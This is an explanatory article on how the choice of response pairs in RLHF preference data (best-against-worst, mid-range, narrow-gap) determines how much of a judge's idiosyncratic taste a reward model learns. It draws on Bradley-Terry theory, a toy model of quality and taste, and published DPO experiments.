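# How the choice of response pairs affects whether reward models learn their judges' idiosyncrasies

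## What a preference label records

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score, which stands in for the judgement of people or of another model. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, train reward models because they have no formula for much of what they want from a response, such as whether an explanation is clear or a joke is funny. Most people can tell which of two explanations is clearer, though, so the training data consist of comparisons. A person (an annotator) or another language model (a judge) compares two responses to the same prompt and marks one as better.

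A preference label mixes several things, including quality that most competent annotators and judges would recognise and the particular taste of whoever gave the label. The trained model may pick up that taste and apply it to every user. How much of it the model picks up depends partly on which two responses the judge was given to compare.

### From sampled responses to a trained model

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

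The middle step begins with a prompt and several responses to it. Language models generate text partly at random, so the developer can sample many different responses from one model. Somebody then picks two to compare. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) describes drawing the two at random from a handful, but there are many other ways to pick them. The annotator or judge compares the two, and the developer records the preferred one as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". Together they make a preference pair.

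A preference label can record less than the annotator reported. In early work on its Claude models, Anthropic gave annotators an eight-point scale, running from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. Lambert notes that training still reduced each answer to a binary signal, so a strong preference for a response and a slight one produced the same label. Annotators may also rank several responses, which developers then split into pairs, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes; a ranking of four responses yields six pairs.

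Lambert estimates that a human label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while a label from a strong language model costs less than a cent. Most of the popular public datasets now rely on language models as judges, and one judge, with one set of tastes, can easily label an entire dataset.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn comparisons into scores, developers use a rule that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score *r*, and that the chance of preferring response A to response B depends on the two scores like this:

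P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero between the two scores gives 50%, a gap of 1 about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%.

Developers usually build the reward model by taking a language model and adding a small final layer that outputs a single number. They train it to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss for each pair:

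loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the model gives both responses the same score, the loss is about 0.69. It falls to 0.05 when the chosen response is three points ahead and rises to 3.05 when it is three points behind. Each correction is proportional to the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin barely changes the model.

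Only differences in score appear in the formula. Adding 100 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, which is why Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, say that the data can identify a reward only up to an additive constant. Similarly, if both responses in a pair use bullet points to the same extent, whatever bullet points add to the score cancels out, and the label carries almost no information about them. A reward model can learn to value a property only from pairs whose two responses differ in it, so the choice of pairs limits what the model can learn.

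The last step of RLHF trains the language model to increase its expected score, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The ideal solution weights each response's original probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the response's score and λ is the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is weak, even a small difference in score greatly changes the responses' relative probabilities.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the same preference pairs without a separate reward model. It applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the language model's own probabilities, measured relative to those of a frozen copy of the starting model. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one.

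### Quality, taste and chance

Lambert's *Lecture 8* shows two poems side by side that two language models wrote in February 2025 when asked for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One is in tidy rhyming couplets, while the other has looser lines and rhymes only occasionally. There is no right answer, and two judges could easily disagree, one picking the couplets and the other the looser poem.

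Both judges would presumably prefer either poem to one that broke off halfway or was about the wrong subject. This agreement is shared quality. If the first judge also prefers regular rhyme whatever the subject, and most other judges do not, that stable preference is an idiosyncrasy. If the first judge sees the same two poems again tomorrow and picks the looser one, for no reason that would recur, the reversal is random error. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) traces such error to ambiguous texts, inconsistent annotators and the random sampling of language models' output.

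As a rough picture, then:

judge's score = shared quality + idiosyncrasy + random error

Real tastes are probably more complicated than a sum (a judge might care about rhyme only in short poems), but the sum is good enough to reason with, and researchers simulate labels in much this way. In *ABC-Align* (2026), for example, each response is a list of 20 numbers, and the true reward is a weighted sum of them. Simulated annotators see the true reward plus random noise. A simulated judge has no noise, but its weights are shifted in a fixed direction by an amount the experimenters control.

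The line between shared quality and idiosyncrasy depends on whose preferences are counted. If most readers like rhyme, a liking for rhyme counts as shared quality under this definition, even if a poet would disagree. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) makes the reference point explicit by giving each annotator a personal probability of preferring one response and defining the population's preference as the average of these probabilities.

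The same work shows how random error averages out. If each label comes from a different, randomly drawn annotator, the share of votes for a response approaches the population's preference, with a variance inversely proportional to the number of labels. For a response that 60% of people prefer, the typical error is about five percentage points with 100 labels and half a point with 10,000. Individual tastes average out along with the errors. If all 10,000 labels come from the rhyme-loving judge instead, the average is just as precise, but it estimates that judge's own preference, including the taste for rhyme, rather than the population's.

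Random errors also largely cancel when the reward model is trained, even if each pair has a single label, because they favour couplets in one pair and free verse in the next. A judge's taste for rhyme doesn't cancel, because it pushes the same way in every pair where one poem rhymes more than the other. Random errors do shrink the reward gap between responses. If a fifth of all labels flip by chance, a response that should win 90% of its comparisons wins only 74%, and the gap that the reward model fits falls from about 2.2 to about 1.0, though the better response still scores higher.

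A small, persistent bias in preference labels can have a large effect on the final model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives an illustrative example in which a fifth of the labels come from annotators whose preferences have shifted by 15 percentage points toward some style. A pair that would have split 50–50 now splits 53–47, and the reward model fits a gap of about 0.12 where there should be none. With a penalty strength λ of 0.1, the final training step would more than triple the odds of the favoured response relative to the other. The example concerns annotators under strain, whose judgement shifts with their working conditions, but the arithmetic is the same for a stable taste.

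Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while labels from language models have little noise and more bias. If that is right, a judge's data can look clean even when it is biased, because the judge may be applying its own taste consistently. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that one anonymous label per annotator cannot separate stable disagreement from chance, though asking the same annotator twice can. An idiosyncrasy leaks when it enters the model that developers train on the labels or scores.

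### Extreme, mid-range and narrow-gap pairs

Suppose a developer samples ten goldfish poems and a judge scores them out of ten. In order of score, they might look like this:

| Poem | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.0 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 8.8 | 8.9 |

An extreme pair has one response near the top and one near the bottom, such as J and A. A mid-range pair has both responses in the middle, such as G and D. A narrow-gap pair has two responses with almost the same score, anywhere in the range. For example, F and E form a narrow-gap pair that is also mid-range, while J and I form one at the very top.

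Pukdee and colleagues describe two common recipes. Best-against-worst always pairs J with A. Best-against-random pairs J with any of the other nine, so one time in nine it pairs J with I, which is about the narrowest gap in the row. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 responses per prompt and treated the scores as a bell curve. They then took seven responses: the highest, the lowest, the one nearest the mean, and those nearest one and two standard deviations above and below it. These give 21 kinds of pair.

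If the scores in the table were in Bradley-Terry units, J would beat A more than 99.9% of the time and J would beat I only 52% of the time. Marks out of ten are not in those units, but the label is still close to certain on an extreme pair and close to a coin toss on a narrow-gap pair. This does not necessarily mean that extreme pairs are the clean ones.

### By whose score is a pair extreme?

The source of the scores in that table makes a large difference. The selection score is the score a developer uses to pick responses for pairing. In the conventional recipe that Xiao and colleagues describe, one reward model scores all the samples, and the highest-scoring sample becomes the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response. The selection score and the label then both come from that same model, and nothing in the process could overrule them.

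Suppose the rhyme-loving judge scores the poems. A poem can score highest because it is good, because it rhymes, or because of a lucky error in its favour, and the top poem probably has some of each. The lowest-scoring poem probably has the reverse. The two poems therefore tend to differ a lot both in rhyme and in the quality that judges agree on, and the chosen poem nearly always rhymes more. The label is close to certain only as a record of what this judge prefers. A numerical model can be used to calculate the relative sizes of the quality and rhyme differences.

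Now suppose a second scorer that is indifferent to rhyme selects the pair, and the rhyme-loving judge only labels it. The top and bottom poems still differ widely in quality, but which one rhymes is more or less a matter of chance. The judge's taste is seldom strong enough to outweigh the difference in quality, so the labels mostly follow quality, and in this case the extreme pair is the cleaner one.

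The contrast reverses when the gap between scores is narrow. If the independent scorer rates two poems about equally, quality will have little effect on the label, and the judge's preference for rhyme may well decide it. If the judge's own scores are almost equal, they already include that preference, so the poem that rhymes more will tend to be worse in other respects, and the label is largely chance.

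Selecting pairs with an independent scorer can pass that scorer's biases to the reward model, even if the scorer never labels anything. Suppose the scorer favours long poems. Its top picks will then be both better and longer than its bottom picks, so a labelling judge with no bias toward length will still choose the longer poem most of the time, because it is also the better one. The benefit of independent selection also assumes that the scorer's biases are unrelated to the judge's.

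These points are inferred from how selection works, and the studies that define these pairs don't settle them. Pukdee and colleagues assume that a single true reward both selects and labels the pairs, so their theory doesn't account for taste. Xiao and colleagues used the same reward model to select and label pairs within each experiment.

### Other choices in building pairs

Developers also choose where the responses come from, and they can label one as preferred based on its source instead of a judge's choice. Lambert reports that for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the chosen responses came from a large Qwen model and the rejected ones from a version about a fiftieth of its size. Developers choose how many responses to sample per prompt, which limits how much the best and worst can differ; five is common, and Xiao and colleagues sampled up to 400. If developers don't allow ties, annotators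 who see no difference must still pick a response, and Saravanan and colleagues show that the resulting labels can look exactly like those from a population evenly divided between the two. Combining several judges should dilute any taste they don't share, although *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) found that its trained combinations of judges were more robust to random noise in their training labels than to systematic bias.

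## What a reward model learns from best-against-worst pairs

A best-against-worst pair consists of the highest- and lowest-ranked of N responses sampled for one prompt, such as poems J and A in the goldfish example. Pukdee and colleagues showed that if a single true reward ranks the responses without error, a reward model trained on such pairs approximately recovers the true ranking, and N mostly affects how many pairs it needs. But in a real pipeline a judge ranks the responses, so the same theorems describe how accurately the reward model copies the judge.

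### The score that the pairs teach

The mathematics is simplest when the chosen and rejected responses come from separate batches. The developer samples five responses and keeps the best, then samples five more and keeps the worst. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) showed in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the Bradley-Terry model fits such data exactly.

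The reason takes only a few lines. Write p₊(A) for the chance that response A turns up as the chosen response, and p₋(A) for the chance that it turns up as the rejected one. Because the batches are separate, the pair "A chosen, B rejected" appears with probability p₊(A) × p₋(B), and the reverse pair with probability p₊(B) × p₋(A). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that A beats B:

odds = [p₊(A) / p₋(A)] ÷ [p₊(B) / p₋(B)]

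In the Bradley-Terry model, the logarithm of these odds is r(A) − r(B), so the score that fits the data is log(p₊ / p₋), up to a constant. With unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible reward model would learn this score, which is called the target.

For best-against-worst pairs the target has a neat form. Let u be a response's percentile among everything the language model might write for that prompt, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and suppose that scores are continuous, so there are no ties. A response at percentile u is the best of N if the other N − 1 all fall below it, so the best response has density N·u^(N−1). Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, use the same formula in a method that trains a language model to imitate the best of N responses, so that it no longer has to sample N of them for every answer.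 By symmetry the worst response has density N·(1−u)^(N−1). The ratio of the two gives

target score = (N − 1) × log(u / (1 − u))

The target is the log-odds of the response's percentile, multiplied by N − 1. A response at the 50th percentile scores zero. One at the 90th scores about 2.2 (log 9) when N is 2 and about 8.8 when N is 5. A model trained with N = 2 would therefore give the 90th-percentile response odds of 9 to 1 over the 50th-percentile one, while a model trained with N = 5 would give it odds of 6,561 to 1.

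Many developers pair the best response with a random one instead. If the random response comes from a separate draw, the target is (N − 1) × log u, which is asymmetric, unlike the best-against-worst target. With N = 5, it puts the 99th percentile only 0.4 above the 90th, but the 10th percentile 9.2 above the 1st. A reward model trained this way separates bad responses from terrible ones much more sharply than good ones from excellent ones.

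Both targets rise with u, so they preserve the ranking of the scores. They don't preserve the spacing, because they depend only on the percentile. If a language model writes twenty nearly identical goldfish poems, the best-against-worst target will still spread them across the whole range.

In practice, developers usually take the best and worst responses from the same batch, which complicates the result. With separate batches, the rejected response is occasionally better than the chosen one, in one pair in six when N = 2 and one in 252 when N = 5. These reversals keep the target finite. Within one batch, the best response is never worse than the worst, so a reward model can always lower its loss by pushing their scores further apart, and there is no finite target. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the size of the scores is limited, the solution for a shared batch approaches the one for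 separate batches as N grows. The difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/(N − 1) for best-against-random pairs and exponentially for best-against-worst pairs. The formula is therefore a decent approximation for large N but a rougher one for N = 2.

### Wide margins, thin coverage

A large N makes the target easier to learn in one way and harder in another. It helps by widening the margin, which is the gap between two responses' target scores. Any reward model trained on limited data gets its scores somewhat wrong, but an error of 3 in the gap can reverse the order of two responses only if the margin is small, such as 2.2, and not if it is 8.8.

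However, best-against-worst pairs cover fewer kinds of comparison. Both responses in a pair lie in the middle half of the range only if all N samples do, which happens with probability 1/2^N, or 25% of the time when N is 2 and 3% when N is 5. The table also includes N = 16, the largest value in the real-data experiments. The table's margins assume separate batches, while its percentages assume a shared batch.

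| | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin between 90th and 50th percentiles, best-against-worst | 2.2 | 8.8 | 33 |
| The same margin, best-against-random | 0.6 | 2.4 | 8.8 |
| Best-against-worst pairs with both responses in the middle half | 25% | 3% | 0.0015% |
| Best-against-random pairs with both responses in the middle half | 25% | 14% | 0.6% |

If only a few responses are possible, the comparisons form a network in which a line joins any two responses that are paired. As N grows, the best-against-random network becomes a star with the best response at its centre, while the best-against-worst network shrinks to a single line between the best response and the worst. A reward model trained on that one comparison learns nothing directly about the responses in between, so its scores for them depend on the features they share with the best and worst responses.

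Pukdee and colleagues measure coverage with a quantity called connectivity. For any two candidate reward models, they divide how much the models' score gaps differ on the training pairs by how much they differ on the test pairs. Connectivity is the smallest such ratio over all the candidates. If it is close to zero, two reward models can look almost identical in training and disagree badly in use. For pairs whose rejected response is drawn independently, they prove a guarantee with an error term proportional to 1/(N² × connectivity). The N² reflects the wider margins, while connectivity may shrink exponentially in N. The theory is weaker for best-against-worst pairs, because the proven upper limit on connectivity doesn't fall towards zero as N grows. The evidence that connectivity declines for these pairs comes from simulations.

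Real datasets give some support to the idea that margin and connectivity both matter. In their earlier paper, Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models separately on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, then tested them all on pairs from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose preference dataset. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which emphasise safety, had wide margins (10.8 and 10.5) but low connectivity to the test pairs (3.3 and 0.9, in units of one ten-thousandth), and their models reached 74% and 75% accuracy. SHP had narrower margins (8.8) but a connectivity of 15, and its models reached 78%. UltraFeedback's own training pairs had the widest margins (11.3) and a connectivity of 9, and their models reached 82%. The four datasets differ in too many other ways for this to prove much, but the pattern is the one the theory predicts.

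Collecting only narrow-gap pairs can also work badly. In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues varied how good the rejected responses were, and found that connectivity fell when they were either too easy or too hard to beat. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, make the best case for near-ties. They assume noisy labels and a learner that must order every pair correctly. The number of labels needed to settle a comparison is then proportional to 1/gap², so halving the gap quadruples the labels needed, and an efficient learner should use most of its labels on the closest pairs. Yet in one of their simulations, a strategy that always asked about the closest-looking pair did much worse than the other strategies. The 40 hardest of the 100 comparisons all varied along one direction, so the strategy kept measuring that direction and neglected the others.

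### What the experiments found

Pukdee and colleagues first tested the trade-off on artificial data. They used 16 items, each a list of 128 random numbers, as both prompts and responses, and a small neural network supplied the true reward. They then trained a second network of the same design on best-of-N pairs, with the rejected item drawn independently, and tested it by weighting all comparisons equally. With few training pairs, larger N gave higher accuracy, but with 8,192 or more, N = 2 matched or beat every larger N. With 131,072 pairs, it led N = 8 by up to 10 percent.

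The second experiment used real text. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, wrote responses to UltraFeedback prompts, and a public reward model called Skywork-Reward-V2 ranked them. The new reward model was a frozen copy of Llama with one trainable layer on top. A large N again helped when pairs were scarce. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2, although the second dataset needed only half as many generated responses. With more pairs, small N became as accurate as large N but, unlike in the first experiment, never more accurate. The researchers suggest that thin coverage did less harm here because the test pairs were not spread evenly over all possible comparisons. Best-against-worst pairs did better than best-against-random pairs when data were scarce and about equally well when data were plentiful.

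The researchers advise, based on these results, a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when labels are cheap, as they are with language-model judges. But counting pairs makes large N look somewhat more efficient than it is. The researchers estimate that finding the best of N responses takes about log₂ N comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which takes N − 1 comparisons. By that count, the 2,048 pairs with N = 16 took about 31,000 comparisons and the 8,192 pairs with N = 2 took about 8,000. This calculation would change if a human annotator could pick a favourite from 16 responses at a glance, but that seems unlikely for long texts.

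They also tried changing the pool of responses instead of N. The margin between two responses grows with the share of the pool that lies between them, so a developer could in principle widen the margins that matter most by generating more responses of intermediate quality. With 512 best-against-random pairs and N = 4, adding low-scoring responses to the pool improved accuracy on a safety dataset, while adding high-scoring ones reduced it. That fits the theory, since mediocre responses fall between harmful and acceptable ones. The results for mathematics and general prompts are harder to interpret. Removing responses from the middle of the range helped in both cases, and the explanations are reasonable but were proposed after the results were known.

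In earlier work, *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) tested best-against-worst pairs on human judgements. They trained a first model on half of a set of human labels for summaries of Reddit posts, then used it to rank 64 new summaries per post. They added the resulting best-against-worst pairs to the human labels to train a second reward model, which raised accuracy on held-out human labels from 70.9% to 72.5%. Adding best-against-random pairs instead lowered accuracy to 69.5%, and adding pairs of two random summaries, labelled by the same first model, lowered it to 70.2%. The researchers attribute the difference to labelling errors, which are rarer when the two responses are far apart in quality.

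### If a judge does the ranking

The theorems still hold if a judge's score replaces the true reward. The percentiles are then those of the judge's ranking, and the target preserves that ranking. If the judge ranks a mediocre rhyming poem above a good unrhymed one, a reward model that has learned its target perfectly will do the same.

In the UltraFeedback experiment, Skywork-Reward-V2 both ranked the training responses and labelled the test pairs, so accuracy there means agreement with Skywork. If Skywork favoured some stylistic habit regardless of quality, a reward model that copied this bias would do better on the test than one that avoided it. The experiment shows how efficiently different pairs transmit a judge's ranking, which is what Pukdee and colleagues set out to measure, but it can't show whether a reward model learned to recognise quality or learned Skywork's idiosyncrasies.

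In their mathematics data, the judge sometimes scored an incorrect solution above a correct solution to the same problem. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with known answers, and the scores of correct and incorrect solutions overlapped substantially. To keep these cases out of the test set, they used only pairs in which the correct solution scored at least two points higher. This made sense for testing the theory, but it also removed the pairs on which copying the judge would have led to wrong answers.

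The *West-of-N* result is better evidence on this point because humans labelled the test pairs, so errors peculiar to the first model would have lowered the measured accuracy. Tastes shared by the human annotators would still have counted as accuracy.

### A simple model of quality and taste

How much of a judge's taste gets into a pair? A small model gives a feel for the answer. It is only an illustration, and its numbers don't describe any real judge. It takes the earlier sum for a judge's score and leaves out random error:

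judge's score = quality + taste

where quality and taste are independent and normally distributed across responses, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. Taste then supplies a fifth of the variance of the judge's score (0.25 out of 1.25).

Suppose first that the judge's own score selects the pair. If the two responses' scores differ by g, taste accounts on average for 0.2g of the gap and quality for 0.8g. This 20% share is the same at every gap size and for every N, because the selection depends only on the total score.

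A second judge might value quality as much as the first but have an independent taste of the same strength. When the first judge's gap is g, the second judge's gap averages 0.8g, with a standard deviation of about 0.95. The second judge therefore picks the same winner 66% of the time when g is 0.5 and 95% of the time when g is 2, even though the share of taste is the same in both cases.

With N = 5, the average best-against-worst pair has a gap of about 2.6, compared with 1.3 for a random pair. The second judge would agree with about 96% of the best-against-worst labels and 80% of the random-pair labels. Taste makes up a fifth of the average gap in both kinds of pair, but a developer who checked the labels against a second judge might well conclude that the best-against-worst data were much cleaner.

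Responses from a single model are often more alike than this. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) mentions that Nvidia sampled several responses from its best model to make the comparisons more challenging. If quality varies less among such responses and style varies as much as before, taste will account for more of the gap. If quality also has a standard deviation of 0.5, taste accounts for half the gap on average, and the second judge still agrees with 88% of the labels at a gap of 2.

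If the pairs are chosen by true quality and the judge only labels them, wide gaps do protect the labels from the judge's taste, as they did with the scorer whose scores didn't depend on rhyme. The judge's taste reverses 24% of the labels at a quality gap of 0.5, but only 0.2% at a gap of 2. No developer has access to true quality, so this is a best case for an independent scorer.

The table compares the three cases. The "suits taste" rows give the share of pairs in which the chosen response better suits the first judge's taste. If taste played no part in the choice, this share would be 50%.

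| How the pair arose | | Gap 0.5 | Gap 1 | Gap 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's own score, varied quality | second judge agrees | 66% | 80% | 95% |
| | suits taste | 56% | 62% | 74% |
| Judge's own score, similar quality | second judge agrees | 61% | 72% | 88% |
| | suits taste | 69% | 84% | 98% |
| True quality, varied quality | second judge agrees | 64% | 86% | 99.5% |
| | suits taste | 74% | 58% | 50% |

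When pairs are selected by the judge's own scores, agreement with a second judge and the influence of the first judge's taste increase together. In the middle case, where the responses are similar and the gap is 2, the second judge agrees with seven in eight labels, but the winner is almost always the response that the first judge's taste favours. When pairs are selected by true quality, a wider gap increases agreement between the judges and reduces the influence of the first judge's taste.

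### Why agreement is not enough

If a second judge agrees with the first, the chosen response would probably win even without the first judge's taste. But a reward model learns from every difference between the two responses, and the label doesn't show which difference mattered. If the winning goldfish poem is wittier and also rhymes more, both judges may pick it for its wit, and the reward model can still learn to score rhyme higher. It is likely to do so if the winner tends to rhyme more across thousands of pairs, because rhyme then helps predict the label.

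Even a guarantee of correct labels wouldn't rule out a reward model learning the ranking model's idiosyncrasies. Pace and colleagues prove that if the ranking model's preference probabilities are within ε of the true ones for every pair, then with a very large N its best-against-worst labels are correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε. An ε of 0.05 would guarantee 90%. But the theorem only covers whether the better response wins, and the winner could also be the response that better fits the ranking model's idiosyncrasies in every pair. The condition is also hard to meet, because it has to hold for the responses that the ranking model rates highest and lowest, where its errors are likely to be largest. The researchers warn that selecting with a large N could exploit those errors, although they saw no sign of it with N = 64.

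Pairs with wide gaps may teach a reward model the judge's taste more weakly, since very few of their labels seem to depend on it. In the version with varied quality, a reward model that ignored taste entirely would match 99.4% of the judge's labels at a judge's gap of 2, but only 74% at a gap of 0.5.

But Bradley-Terry training keeps rewarding larger gaps between chosen and rejected responses even after the order is right. Suppose the reward model's score is a × quality + b × taste, and the judge weights the two equally, so copying the judge means a = b. With any other weights, pairs that have the same gap for the judge have different gaps for the reward model. Because the loss is convex, the smaller gaps raise it more than the larger gaps lower it. For a given average gap, the loss is therefore lowest when the reward model's gaps are all the same, which means a = b. This is true whether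 the judge's gap is 0.5 or 2, so in either case the reward model learns the judge's whole taste, given enough labels from one consistent judge.

The labels need to be varied. If the better poem always rhymed more, in exact proportion to its quality, no number of labels would let the reward model distinguish rhyme from quality. The reward model must also be able to detect the property in question.

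Even from pairs selected by true quality, a reward model eventually learns the judge's taste in full, because it can reproduce every label only by weighting taste and quality equally. But it learns this from the labels where taste overturned quality, and at a quality gap of 2 there are only about 23 of these in 10,000 pairs, compared with about 2,400 at a gap of 0.5. A reward model with limits on the size of its scores, or one whose training stops early, would probably give taste much less weight than the judge does.

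Increasing N magnifies the effects of both quality and taste on the target, but it doesn't change the balance between them either. For example, two responses of average quality, one neutral to the judge's taste and the other one standard deviation more to its liking, sit at the 50th and 67th percentiles of the judge's ranking. With separate batches, the target probability that the second response is preferred is 67% when N = 2 and 95% when N = 5, although the two are equally good.

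## Training experiments with wide, moderate and narrow gaps

The theory of best-of-N pairs predicts that wide gaps make a judge's ranking easier to learn but somewhat reduce coverage. Several groups have tested this by training models on pairs with different gaps and comparing their performance. Most found that a model learns little from two responses that score almost the same. The widest gaps gave the best results in some experiments and the worst in others.

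### Twenty-one ways to pair the same responses

The most detailed experiment comes from Xiao and colleagues, who started with four models, two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Each model wrote 200 responses to every prompt, and a public reward model called ArmoRM scored them. For each prompt, the researchers paired the seven responses described earlier in all 21 possible ways, always with the higher-scoring response as the chosen one. They then used DPO to train each starting model separately on each of the 21 pairings, producing 84 trained models.

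They then tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 questions. A version of GPT-4 compares each model's answers with GPT-4's own, and the model's score is its win rate, adjusted so that longer answers gain no advantage.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a win rate of 23.75% before training. Pairing responses two standard deviations above the mean with responses two below raised it to 48.18%, and this pairing usually did best for the other starting models too. The conventional recipe, which pairs the highest and lowest of five responses, reached 45.23%, while pairing the highest and lowest of all 200 reached 43.11%. A narrow-gap pairing, with responses two standard deviations and one standard deviation above the mean, reached only 34.63%.

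The researchers repeated part of the experiment with 400 responses per prompt. The table gives the win rates in percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with positions in standard deviations from the mean.

| Chosen response | Rejected: lowest | −2 | −1 | Mean | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 42.0 | 49.1 | 48.3 | 48.2 | 42.3 | 28.4 |
| +2 | 39.4 | 50.7 | 48.4 | 46.8 | 35.2 | – |

The win rate changes fairly little as the rejected response moves from two standard deviations below the mean to the mean. It falls sharply when the rejected response is close to the chosen one or is the lowest of the 400.

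The drop at the bottom seems to come from using the lowest response, since the size of the gap can't explain it. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest and lowest of 400 responses each lie about three standard deviations from the mean. Pairing the highest with a response at −2 standard deviations then gives the same gap, about five standard deviations, as pairing a response at +2 with the lowest. The models trained on these pairs scored 49.1% and 39.4%, respectively.

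Three of the 21 pairings were mid-range pairs, with both responses within one standard deviation of the mean. The researchers instead recommend taking the chosen response from at least two standard deviations above the mean, because when the rejected response was two standard deviations below the mean, the win rate rose as the chosen response moved up. But mid-range pairs did no damage, since none of the 84 models did worse than its starting model.

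Some extra runs suggest that chance differences between training runs are about a point or less. The researchers also looked for responses three and four standard deviations from the mean, but 200 samples rarely contain anything that far out, so they mostly got the highest and lowest responses again. These near-repeats gave 48.1% to 48.3% when they varied the chosen response and 43.1% to 44.1% when they varied the rejected one. The three-point advantage over the conventional recipe is less certain. The researchers quote another group's result of 48.2% for the same five-response recipe on the same model, so two implementations of that recipe differ by as much as the best pairing and the conventional one do.

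### Overfitting to the scorer's errors

Xiao and colleagues suggest that models trained on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses overfit to statistical outliers. If so, a model trained on the most extreme of several hundred responses might be learning the scorer's errors and idiosyncrasies, which would matter a lot for leakage.

Of six pairings whose training loss the researchers recorded, pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one gave the lowest loss but not the best performance. As they increased the number of responses from 5 to 20, 60 and 400, the training loss fell towards a floor, while the win rate rose from 45.2% to 46.9%, then fell to 43.0% and 42.0%.

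However, easy pairs would also produce a low training loss, because a model can quickly learn to tell a good answer from a very bad one without learning any of the scorer's errors. The results are also lopsided. Scoring errors should raise the score of the highest of 200 responses about as much as they lower the score of the lowest, yet choosing the highest response did no harm. Pairing it with a response at −2 gave 48.12%, almost the same as the best pairing.

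The researchers' mathematical argument is inconclusive. They show that the expected gap between the highest and lowest of n scores grows roughly as √(log n), and argue that the loss then saturates and weakens the training signal. But the gap in the DPO loss comes from the language model's own probabilities, not from ArmoRM's scores, and a weak signal is not necessarily misleading. The argument would also apply equally to both ends of the range.

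A more mundane explanation is that the lowest of 400 responses is often broken, for instance cut off or in the wrong language. The model rarely writes such responses, so learning to avoid them would improve it very little. This would explain why only the bottom end causes problems, but it is a guess. Rescoring the lowest responses with a second reward model, or reading a sample of them, would help distinguish the two explanations.

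### Moderate gaps between good responses

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found in *AIR* that the widest gaps did badly, using a much more varied set of responses. They too trained language models with DPO, starting from the open model Tulu-3-8B-SFT. For each prompt, they took four responses from this model and four from other open models, out of a pool of 17 models in all. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored every response from 0 to 9.

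One experiment compared pairs with narrow gaps of one point, moderate gaps of two or three points, and wide gaps of four points or more. Averaged across benchmarks, moderate gaps beat narrow ones by 1.29 points and wide ones by 5.42. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, moderate gaps beat narrow ones by only 0.2 points and wide ones by 11.8. Narrow gaps were nearly as good as moderate ones here, but did poorly in the 21-pairing experiment.

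The quality of the chosen response mattered more than the gap. He et al. kept the mix of gaps the same and varied the chosen response's score. Training on pairs whose chosen response scored 8 or 9 gave results 9.35 points higher on average than training on pairs where it scored 6 or less. When they added their improvements one at a time to a dataset of 14,000 pairs, moderate gaps raised the average by 0.45 points and high-scoring chosen responses raised it by another 1.36.

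The pool of responses may explain why wide gaps did so badly. Sixteen of the 17 models in the pool had average scores between 5.4 and 7.2, while Phi-3-mini averaged 3.6. It probably supplied many of the rejected responses in the wide-gap pairs, so a reward model could lower its loss just by recognising Phi-3-mini's responses.

A related experiment makes this more plausible. He and colleagues built one dataset in which every chosen response came from the model in training and every rejected response came from another model. The average score on three benchmarks was 23.4, compared with 29.4 for a dataset that mixed the sources. Swapping the sources lowered it to 15.9. The researchers suspect that the models learned superficial signs of where a response came from. They also point out that the swapped dataset teaches a model to suppress its own outputs, which would be harmful in itself.

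### The case for wide gaps

Pace and colleagues made an early case for extreme pairs. In their experiments with summaries, they added pairs made from the best and worst of N candidates to human-labelled data. The benefit grew as N rose to 64, and keeping only the pairs the ranking model was most confident about helped further. When the reward model picked the best of 64 candidate summaries, its pick beat an ordinary summary 90.4% of the time, up from 85.2% with human labels alone.

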